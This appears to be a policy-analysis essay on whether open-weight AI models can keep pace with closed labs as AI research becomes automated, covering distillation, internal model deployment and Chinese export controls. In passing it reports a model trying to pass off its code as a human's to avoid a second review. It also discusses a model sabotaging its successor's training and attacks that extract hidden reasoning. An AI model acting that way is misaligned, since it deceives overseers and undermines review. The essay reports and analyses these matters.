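METR's time horizons could show how well open models handle longer tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR has human experts and models attempt the same tasks, then fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the experts' times. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear criteria for success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

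The last open model in the page's record of updates is Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. By May 2026, METR had added eight more closed models but no open ones. Open models take extra work because METR has to find a suitable company to host them. METR also has limited staff and gives priority to models that matter for its risk assessments. The newest open models therefore have no measured horizon on this page, which is not a sign that they would do badly.

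Even an up-to-date time horizon would be of limited use near the threshold. METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. Its November tests add much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In September, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5.1 on two research tasks. In one, called Sunlight, an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. The other was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Running the leading open models on the same tasks would be one of the most useful ways to find out how far behind they are in research.

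Without such tests, the best estimate is that open models fall short in long projects and in judgement. On Terminal-Bench, the gap was wider on harder tasks, and UK AISI found longer lags on complete cyberattacks than on narrow hacking tasks. Judgement is harder to assess because even the best closed models are weak at parts of it, so an open model could match them on TASTE because both do little better than guessing.

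TasteVal's trend gives a rough estimate of how a lag would affect open models' ability to choose experiments. If they follow the same path as closed models, with efficiency doubling every three months, an open model eight months behind Opus 5.5 would be only about a third as efficient as the best human experts. Eight months is the lag CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model four months behind would nearly match the experts. The difference would matter most to a holder with few chips, because poorly chosen experiments waste scarce compute.

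## Why open developers catch up, and what a lag of months means when research speeds up

Most open-weight developers have far less computing power than the labs they follow. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI's advantage was even larger.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates that effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips, has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenfold compute handicap should be about a year behind. But a lag of four months corresponds to a handicap of only about 2.2 times, and a lag of eight months to about 4.6 times, so open developers are making up a factor of roughly two to five. They can do this by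 copying the frontier labs' methods, inventing better ones, or training on the output of the labs' models.

### Copying and inventing

Repeating a result costs less than finding it, because the second lab already knows it is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months from limited public information. OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, had several imitators within months, some of them trained with several times less compute. In his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert suggests that Chinese labs owe much of their efficiency to concentrating on catching up, while American labs spend heavily on large, uncertain steps.

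Copying has limits. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day it was released would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so they evidently still have a lot to work out for themselves.

Open developers also work out some new techniques themselves. Moonshot says Kimi K3 turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2 did. One of its techniques, Attention Residuals, lets each layer of the network draw selectively on earlier layers. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this technique needed 20 per cent less training compute to match a standard one, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Another technique builds on academic work from late 2024. Chinese labs also build on one another's published methods. In *Open models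 in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) considers this a real advantage over Silicon Valley, where people share technical secrets in private conversations.

Inventions like these narrow the gap only if they help open developers more than closed ones. Closed labs can read Moonshot's papers too, and they improve their own methods without publishing them. Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain over its previous model therefore doesn't mean it gained that much on Anthropic. Epoch AI doubts that labs with little compute find new methods faster than labs with a lot of it, since testing ideas takes compute.

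### Learning from a stronger model's output

Distillation helps a developer that is behind to catch up. The developer sends a stronger model many prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar text. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9, so a model can be too small to come close to the larger model's performance this way.

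Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs several-fold, but less than tenfold. That would be enough to explain most of the factor of two to five.

Lambert thinks distillation contributes less than that, and that its contribution is shrinking. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he places its main use early in post-training, when a model learns by imitating examples from datasets of about a million prompts. Labs have greatly expanded the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes and failures. A stronger model's output is most useful for getting started in an unfamiliar field. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

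How much a follower gains from distillation also depends on which outputs it can get. In November 2026, OpenAI described an experiment with two student models built on the same base, one trained on a stronger model's full reasoning and the other on the summaries and final answers that customers see. The first generally did better on cybersecurity tests, according to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news article. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes distillation less useful, at least in that field, although a student can still learn something from the summaries and answers.

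### The case against Kimi K3

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese developers of relying on distillation as the "core" of their strategy. The agencies allege that six companies extracted billions of tokens, or word fragments, from American models, often through middlemen who hid where the requests came from. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

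The dates make the claim about Fable 5 hard to believe. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that a White House adviser had made the same accusation in July, and that a Moonshot employee replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. He counted from 1 July, but even counting from Fable 5's first release on 9 June gives only about five weeks, which is very little time to collect data, train on it and then do reinforcement learning. Lambert concludes that Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3.

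The agencies also name older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out early enough that they could have been used to train Kimi K3. But knowing that Moonshot took billions of tokens doesn't tell us how much of Kimi K3's ability came from them. Some of the advisory's details are also doubtful. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 wasn't released until August 2025.

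The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a more interesting argument for the accusation. Kimi K3 did well on general tests but could not complete any browser attacks. Anthropic's safeguards block requests for advanced attacks, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few of them, and a model trained on it would have the same weakness. Kimi K3's results fit this explanation, but they would look the same if Moonshot had put less work into hacking. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by September, so an open developer can acquire the skill somehow.

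### What Kimi K3.1 Pro adds

American labs strengthened their defences against distillation over the summer, and for about two months no Chinese developer released a major flagship model. Some observers took the gap as evidence that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. Then Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, calls it the most direct counterexample to that theory.

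Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. Kimi K3.1 Pro's public lag was 64 days, down from 95 for Kimi K3. If distillation had been the core of Moonshot's method, we would expect tighter defences to have lengthened the lag.

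But the test was flawed. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model uses the same base as Kimi K3, with much more reinforcement learning on top. Anything Kimi K3 had learned from American models would have carried over. The defences were also still weak. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) reports OpenAI's internal tests of attempts to extract hidden reasoning. These succeeded 54 per cent of the time against September's GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out after Kimi K3.1 Pro.

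In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI alleges that there was an operation to extract its models' reasoning and dates the first signs to early July. That was too late to help Kimi K3 much but early enough to help its successor. OpenAI linked part of the operation to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that it offered no hard evidence.

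Distillation probably saves open developers some months of work, especially in new fields. Moonshot probably doesn't rely mainly on it, because the improvement from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro came mostly from reinforcement learning, where a teacher's answers help least. A better test of how much distillation matters will be the first Chinese flagship with a new base model and training data collected after November 2026.

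### What a lag is worth

Suppose a leading lab crosses the threshold and then works *s* times as fast as before. During a lag of *L* months, it makes

*L* × *s*

months of progress at the old pace. A four-month lag is worth 8 months of progress at double speed, roughly METR's estimate of Anthropic's current pace, and 40 months at tenfold speed. *L* has to include any time the leader keeps its model to itself. With three months of holding time and a public lag of four, tenfold speed would put the leader 70 months ahead, or nearly six years.

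The gap in progress stops growing once the follower also automates AI research and works at the same constant speed as the leader. At tenfold speed, the follower stays behind by what would have been 40 months of progress at the old pace. It still reaches each new level of ability four months after the leader, so measuring only the lag in calendar time would show no change.

If research keeps speeding up, the gap keeps growing even when the follower speeds up in the same way. In the last column of this table, each developer works at double speed for the first four months after crossing, fourfold speed for the next four, and eightfold speed for the four after that. The follower crosses at month 4 and works at the old pace until then.

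| Months since the leader crossed | Gap at constant double speed | Gap at rising speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 12 | 8 | 32 |

The gaps are in months of progress at the old pace. The follower is four months behind in calendar time throughout.

Open developers may well speed up less than the leader, since they have fewer chips for running AI researchers and testing their ideas. The calendar lag then grows as well. If the leader works at tenfold speed and the follower at fivefold speed, progress that would normally take three years takes the leader 3.6 months and the follower 7.2, so a lag of four months grows to 7.6. But if the leader starts to run out of improvements, its progress slows while the follower is still moving quickly, and the gap closes.

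### Forethought's simulation

Forethought used a simulation to estimate how fast the leader would progress. The simulation starts when a lab can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives the lab 900 times as much research labour. The number of chips stays fixed, but better software gives the lab more research labour from them, and that labour improves the software further.

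The main quantity is the time it takes for software to become twice as efficient. After each doubling, the simulation updates it:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

Here *r* measures the returns to research, and *p* is smaller when additional researchers working in parallel contribute less. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. Forethought's median estimate of *r* is 1.2. At that value, with *p* set to 1 for simplicity, each doubling would take about 11 per cent less time than the one before. If *r* were 0.8, each would take about 19 per cent more. Forethought thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that progress accelerates at first. As software approaches its physical or mathematical limits, *r* falls towards zero and progress stops.

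The effect of a lag also depends heavily on the initial jump in speed. Forethought expects software progress to become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. It attributes half of past AI progress to software and half to additional compute, so an eightfold speed-up in software with no new chips would make overall progress four times as fast. At that speed, a four-month lag would equal 16 months of progress at the earlier pace.

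Running the simulation many times with different values gives these probabilities:

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

The average public lag is also four months, so Forethought's figures imply about a 40 per cent chance that the leader would gain at least three years of progress before an open model matched the leader's starting model. Progress from GPT-3.5 to o3 took about three years.

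Forethought describes this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the exact numbers. The simulation leaves out pauses for safety checks or legal review, which would slow the leader down, and new chips, which would speed the leader up. Much depends on how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiment compute, and people disagree about that. Forethought cites Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency, which is worth about a year of recent progress. If they are right, the leader would get about a year ahead and then slow down, and open developers would have a good chance of catching up.

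### Whether a late model is irrelevant

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Andrew Dickson debated what a gap between open and closed models would mean. Kokotajlo co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. Dickson wrote a post objecting to forecasts that leave out open models, which were then about a year behind closed ones.

In the comments, Dickson took an example from the scenario. In February 2028, a closed model can produce plans for mirror life, an artificial organism that could destroy the biosphere. With a one-year lag, anyone could have a model with the same ability by February 2029. The developers in the scenario also fear losing control of their 2027 models. Dickson asked how a rogue AI with those abilities could be terrifying in 2027 and not worth mentioning in 2028, when some people would run it without safeguards.

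Kokotajlo replied that a minor lab might release an equivalent of the scenario's February 2027 model in 2028. By then, the leaders would have large numbers of superintelligent systems working in the economy and the military. Those systems would probably discover a terrorist group using the open model to build a biological weapon. Even if a group made mirror life, the systems would know how to stop it or limit the damage. He said he was not confident in this, but wrote that a year is already a long time in AI, and that during an intelligence explosion it is "so long that it means irrelevance". Dickson asked for evidence, since many AI researchers do not find this obvious. Kokotajlo answered that it depends on how fast AI takes off, and follows naturally from the speed AI 2027 describes.

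The two are mostly talking about different things. Kokotajlo's argument is strong on relative power. A developer 40 months behind is unlikely to win a market, a cyberattack or a war against the leader, and crossing the threshold late gives it no obvious way to overtake. The shorter lags of 2026 do little to change this, because at tenfold speed even four months is a very large gap.

Dickson is right about absolute danger. Better models elsewhere don't raise the level of ability needed to design a pathogen. The old model becomes harmless only if someone uses the newer ones to build defences and those defences reach everybody it could hurt. Kokotajlo expects this to happen, but the leader's speed doesn't guarantee it. A lab at tenfold speed might design a vaccine in days, but factories, clinical trials and hospitals might take as long as they do now, and society would still have only four calendar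 months to prepare.

Kokotajlo's argument also depends on the leader continuing to make progress. If the leader stopped after getting 40 months ahead, an open developer working at ten times the normal speed would catch up in four months.

### How to tell whether the lag is widening

The release lags that Raschka measured range from 64 to 175 days, so a single slow release would show very little. A lag of more than 175 days would be more informative. If no open model has matched Claude Fable 5.2's score on the Progress Index by the end of May 2027, the lag will have passed that mark.

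The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same, so both need tracking. Using METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete, Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could. If closed models began doubling every 2.75 months and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, that ratio would rise to about 3. The ratio could also reach 3 without any speedup in closed research, if the lag grew to almost nine months.

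So far there is no sign of either. Mozilla found that the task length was doubling faster for open models, every 3.9 months.

If the lag starts to grow, automated research will be only one possible cause. Leading labs are also buying more chips, have made distillation much harder since November, and may wait longer to release their best models. The most useful comparison would be with closed developers that have plenty of chips but weaker models for doing research, because better defences against distillation should hurt them less than Chinese open developers. If these closed developers fell behind the leader at the same time as the open developers, and the leader's growth in compute did not explain it, automated research would be the most likely cause. METR found a larger speed-up at Anthropic than across all developers, which may be an early sign of this, though METR suggests other explanations.

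## Keeping research models inside the lab to lengthen the lead

A lab that reaches automated AI research can keep the model internal. Its own researchers still have full use of it, but other developers get no output to train on, so they can't distill it. They also can't test how long it works unaided or where it fails. If the lab doesn't disclose the model, they don't know that such a system exists, and they have less reason to commit a large training run to the methods behind it.

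Labs have not been very secretive so far. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites two public displays of unreleased models: Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's solutions to hundreds of mathematics problems. Rivals could not use either model, but they learned what the models could do.

### Three months of holding and four of lag

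If a lab keeps a model internal for three months and open-weight models match it four months after its release, open weights arrive in month seven. Holding the model for three more months would push this to month ten only if followers can't start until the release.

The table gives the month in which open weights arrive, with the public lag in brackets. In the middle column, followers can do five months of work on their own, starting the day the leader crosses the threshold, and then need two months with the released model.

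| Holding time | All the work waits for release | Two months of work wait | Nothing waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 (4) | 7 (4) | 7 (4) |
| 6 months | 10 (4) | 8 (2) | 7 (1) |
| 9 months | 13 (4) | 11 (2) | 7 (weights come first) |

In the last column, keeping the model inside the lab does not slow followers at all, and after seven months anyone can download an equally capable one. A shrinking public lag could therefore mean either that open developers are getting faster or that closed labs are releasing later.

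Holding a model back lengthens the lag between its public release and an open-weight match only if followers learn less from the release than they normally would. That could happen if the lab skipped several releases, leaving followers without intermediate models to study. It could also happen if the lab hid the public model's reasoning or stopped it from helping with AI research. If such limits stretched the followers' work after release from four months to six, then with a three-month hold, open weights would arrive nine months after the lab first had the model.

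Hacking is the closest thing we have to a test of whether withholding a model slows competitors. Anthropic never released Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, and its later public model, Claude Fable 5, passes hacking requests to a weaker model. Zhipu still caught up within months on building complete attacks. It may have learned something from other companies' models, but it evidently didn't need Anthropic's outputs. The middle column is probably closest to the truth, since distillation explains only part of how open developers catch up.

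### Models that labs have held back

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. In April it announced the model but offered it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Claude Mythos*, a review of the model's documentation, notes that OpenAI's GPT-2 was the only earlier model to start out with no public release. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for security reasons, because anyone with a credit card could have used it to find unknown flaws in every major operating system.

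Fable 5 followed on 9 June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that it has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, with additional safeguards, and that Mythos 5 goes only to vetted partners. By then, Anthropic's staff had used a model of this class for 105 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open model that passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index, came out 148 days after Fable 5, which was 253 days, or a little over eight months, after Anthropic's staff began using such a model. This somewhat overstates the lag, because the version they had in February was an early one.

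OpenAI seems to have held GPT-6 Astra for less time. A chart the company published shows its median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from roughly $150 a day in July to about $600 in late August. Willison (2026) guesses that staff got Astra in late July, which would mean OpenAI held it for five or six weeks before releasing it to the public in early September. The model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May was also used internally, and OpenAI was still studying its behaviour in that setting when it announced the result.

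In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton measures the gap between internal and public models in ability instead of days. From METR's chart of Anthropic's models, he calculates that the best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of the best public one between late February and late September. Epoch AI found that 8 points separated open and closed models when the lag was four months. At that rate, 5 points would be about two and a half months, though the comparison is loose because Anthropic's scores come from its own version of the Epoch index.

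OpenAI held GPT-4 for much longer than it appears to have held Astra, so these cases don't show a trend towards longer holds. But each month of internal use is now worth more. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that staff using Mythos Preview felt on average four times as productive.

### Fable 5's limits on AI development

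A lab can also sell a model while withholding one of its uses. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller programs that check requests for work that could speed up frontier AI development. The system card's examples are pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many chips, and AI chip design.

Users could not see these limits in the version that Anthropic released on 9 June. The original system card text, which Willison reproduces, described altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training to make its answers less effective. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Researchers objected within hours and the company apologised the next day, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Since its revision on 11 June, the system card has described a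 refusal that users can see. Anthropic's apps send the request to the latest Opus model and notify the user. Developers who connect their own software get an error with a reason, unless they have opted in to the same fallback.

Anthropic's stated motive is to avoid speeding up developers whose models would pose similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", rather than to protect its lead. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* interprets this as a worry about rivals, particularly in China. Both motives lead to the same policy, so we can't infer from the policy which one matters more.

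The limits probably don't slow followers much. Anyone who triggers them can still use Opus, and Moonshot can use Kimi K3 for its own research without permission. The classifiers are also narrow by design, and a developer could probably get much of the same help by asking for ordinary-looking pieces of code. Such limits would matter more after the threshold, when a blocked request might be for a complete research project.

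### What cuts a hold short

Money is the most obvious pressure on a lab to release its new models. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion a year in August 2026, and describe GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the tasks that produced it. A lab that withholds its newest model can keep selling the previous one, but if open models trail by four months, its customers will soon be able to download an equivalent. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, argues that open models don't need to win customers to limit what closed labs can charge.

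Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, expects this pressure to weaken. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), he notes that a public release takes a lot of work that doesn't advance research, including safeguards, interfaces, legal review and training in skills such as making slides. Each release could also provoke a public backlash over lost jobs. The leading lab might reasonably expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current model for a few extra months. Holding models back depends on investors who are willing to wait, and Anthropic now has public shareholders.

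A lab also can't control when its rivals release their models. If several labs are nearly tied, followers get a model to study as soon as one of them releases. Suppose one lab crosses the threshold and plans to hold its model for nine months, but a second crosses two months later and releases after one. Followers then have a model to study in month three, and the first lab's remaining six months of secrecy deny them very little. A rival may also publish weights. Meta released its closed model Muse Wonder in October 2026 and, three days later, the weights of the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open.

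Secrets also leak. More than two dozen people familiar with the labs' internal debates spoke to Mills about unreleased models. Researchers who change jobs can take what they remember of the methods with them, though not the weights. This probably helps other American labs first, because they are the most likely to hire them.

Anyone who stole the weights would have the model immediately, however long the lab planned to keep it inside. Anthropic concedes in its system card that a determined and well-resourced state could have a "significant chance" of getting at the biological capabilities of Mythos 5 without safeguards, for instance by stealing its weights, though the company did not believe that such states were prioritizing this. A government that stole a research-capable model would have good reasons to keep it secret, so theft would not necessarily lead to open weights, but it would destroy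 American labs' lead over the competitor they most often say they fear.

### Laws on internal use

No current law limits how long a developer can keep a model internal. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state a summary every quarter. Measure 7.1 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to describe how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither text specifies what developers must disclose about internal deployment or what they must make public.

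Many rules were written for products. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that some obligations begin only when a company places a system on the market, and that others exempt research without clearly separating it from everyday internal use. A model used to improve other models could fall on either side of that boundary. State rules may not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden much of state law.

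Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now proposes a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, in which a lab could not use a newly trained model to help build a better one. If a lab held a model for three months under a 90-day wait, it would deny its rivals the model for that time but gain almost no research from it. Patel would also require the model to be publicly available throughout the wait, although the lab could make it refuse to do frontier AI research for customers. Brinton would go further and let labs use only released models for their own research. Under either Patel's or Brinton's rule, a lab could still hold a model, but it could not use the hold to get further ahead.

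### Concentrated power and hidden risk

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the Fable 5 limits because Anthropic kept for itself the use that it denied to others. He proposed instead that the lab with the best model should not use it for frontier AI research, and that everyone else should have access to it. The frontier would then stay where it was "by definition", and no lab could get further ahead of the rest. Howard does not want a slowdown himself, and would prefer to open self-improvement to as many people as possible. He proposed the rule as one that a lab should accept if it claims to want a slowdown.

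The rule would not stop frontier models from improving. A lab in second place could use the best model to build a better one, and the ban would then apply to that lab instead. The former leader could use the new model to retake the lead, so progress might continue at nearly the same pace. But Howard's argument about power does not depend on a slowdown, and the rule would work much better on that point, because the leading lab could not use its own model to extend its lead.

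Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, told his followers that concentrating these capabilities slows science and harms humanity overall. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the company that is ahead should decide how fast everyone develops AI.

Open weights are a stronger check on such power than access to a company's service. Anthropic was able to weaken Fable 5's answers without its customers noticing, and it could do so again or close their accounts. Nobody can weaken or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. With open weights, a university or a small country could continue its own AI research whatever the leading labs decided, and outsiders could study a research-capable system's behavior themselves.

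Open weights are still only a limited check on the leader. Weights released seven months after the leader automates AI research could be years of progress behind its current model, and most people who hold them would have far fewer chips. Open weights would protect people from being cut off and keep prices down, but they would not by themselves stop the leader from gaining a decisive advantage. How long the leader can keep its model inside the lab, and what it may do with the model during that time, matter more for preventing that.

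Keeping a model secret also hides its dangers. Patel argues that if a lab can't trust its safeguards enough to release a model, it should be even less willing to let the model build a successor, because a model that sabotaged its successor's training could do more harm than one that helped a criminal. He thinks a lab must solve all the problems that public release requires, and others, before it automates research. This is right about models that might act against their developers, but less convincing about misuse, because public release exposes a model to thousands of strangers trying to get help with a weapon and internal use doesn't. Mythos Preview could be too dangerous to sell and still be reasonably safe for staff to use. Even so, Anthropic itself told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

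### How labs have used the time

The main argument for a hidden lead is that it gives a careful lab room to slow down. A lab seven months ahead of open developers could stop for several months to work on safety and still be first. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that capabilities should advance more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that a leading company can do more to pull the rest of the industry towards safe practices, and that Anthropic has at times given up substantial parts of its commercial lead.

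Holding models inside the lab has improved safety in some cases. OpenAI found unwanted behaviour in its unit-distance model that its usual evaluations had missed, and credits the discovery to limited, monitored internal use. Anthropic spent part of the time between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 working on the safeguards that made a general release possible. Project Glasswing's partners used the same months to find and fix flaws. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

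But the labs were still using the models for research. Anthropic's system card mentions extensive internal use of Mythos 5 before its release, and lists mistakes that staff encountered. In one case, the model tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. OpenAI's spending on coding agents quadrupled in the weeks when its researchers probably had sole access to Astra. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Unreleased models were also behind the hack of Hugging Face, so withholding a model from customers did not prevent it from harming outsiders.

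Under its first voluntary waiting period, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into improving future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. If the lab kept the model internal for three months, it would still have about eleven weeks to use it to get further ahead.

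So the labs have used some of the time for safety, mostly to make models fit for sale and to catch faults that appeared in use, but there is little evidence that safety has been the main use. *You can't patch yesterday's AI* (Mcmurchie, 2026) claims, without giving a source, that Anthropic spends 6 per cent of its research compute on safety. A lab that wanted to show that safety was the main use could publish the share of research compute it spent on safety in each holding period. It could also disclose some of what Charnock and colleagues suggest, such as how long its models work without human direction and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

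## Whether Chinese developers would keep releasing weights near the threshold

The open models closest to the frontier come from Chinese companies, so whether open weights capable of AI research are released depends largely on what those companies and their government decide. The companies have steadily published strong models since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, mainly because publishing suited their business. Some of their reasons for publishing would change if a model could do AI research.

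### Why Chinese companies began to publish

Lambert, who has visited many of the Chinese labs, thinks their core strategy, like that of Anthropic or OpenAI, is to build the most capable model they can. He writes in Interconnects that they turned to open weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area. A foreign company may not want to send its data to an unfamiliar start-up in Beijing, but it can run downloaded weights on its own machines. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that a single good release can win many users without a sales team or marketing, and that many AI companies have raised large sums on less. A widely admired model probably also helps a lab recruit.

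Publishing weights also cost these companies little revenue at first. Chinese businesses adopted AI later than American ones, so there was little paid demand to lose.

A shortage of chips made releasing weights more attractive. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains that American export controls leave Chinese labs without enough hardware to meet demand for their models. Once the weights are public, hosting companies such as Databricks can run the model on their own chips, so the developer gains influence without adding hardware. Moonshot ran into this limit in July 2026, when it stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3. It could still earn money from existing subscribers and from developers who paid to use the model through its servers.

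The strategy has worked well for reaching users abroad. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of language model downloads on Hugging Face over a year, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster citing the platform's report. A Chinese official put total global downloads of Chinese models above 10 billion in July, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). Automated systems often download the same files many times, so the second figure is a poor measure of the number of users.

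### Xi Jinping's speech

On 17 July 2026, about a day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. To Lambert's knowledge, no senior Chinese leader had spoken publicly about open-source AI before that week. In the first of the speech's four main observations, Xi calls on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (*Full text*, official English version; Xi, 2026). In the second, he asks for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control", and near the end he returns to the danger of losing control.

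Lambert took the speech as a commitment to open models. He inferred that the Chinese government saw little risk in the frontier models of the time, since it would otherwise have acted. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks this reads too much into one line. Chinese leaders routinely insist on both development and security, and Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two for open models.

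Webster's reading has held up better. Officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models since June, in closed meetings involving Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The government published a draft three months after the speech.

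### The draft export controls

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. The commerce ministry's notice, 商务部 (2026), invited comments until 15 November. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies from the day of the notice until a final catalogue takes effect.

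The draft bans exports of AI technology for generating malicious code. It also bans exports of the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive state data and of agents for defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Restricted technologies are a separate category, which companies may export with a licence. In a Chinese magazine article, 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists the conditions for large models. Meeting any one of these is enough to make a model's core technology restricted:

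- at least 10²⁶ calculations in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- ability that ranks in the world's top ten

The article applies these conditions to four current models:

| Model | Condition it meets | Weights | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Over 2 trillion parameters | Open | Exempt, because already public |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion parameters | Open version | Open version exempt |
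| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Top ten (1.6 trillion parameters) | Open | Exempt, because already public |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion parameters | Closed | Restricted |

The exemption covers only technology that is already public, so a restricted model would need a licence for its first release. But in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson promised automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology, with approval more or less on filing. Selling access through an app or a programming interface falls outside the controls. Installing a restricted closed model on servers abroad requires a licence, although a company that uses its own overseas cloud could also get an automatic one.

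The draft is close to the lightest option officials discussed over the summer. Publishing a model's weights would be easier than installing a closed model in a foreign customer's data centre, even though publishing gives up far more control.

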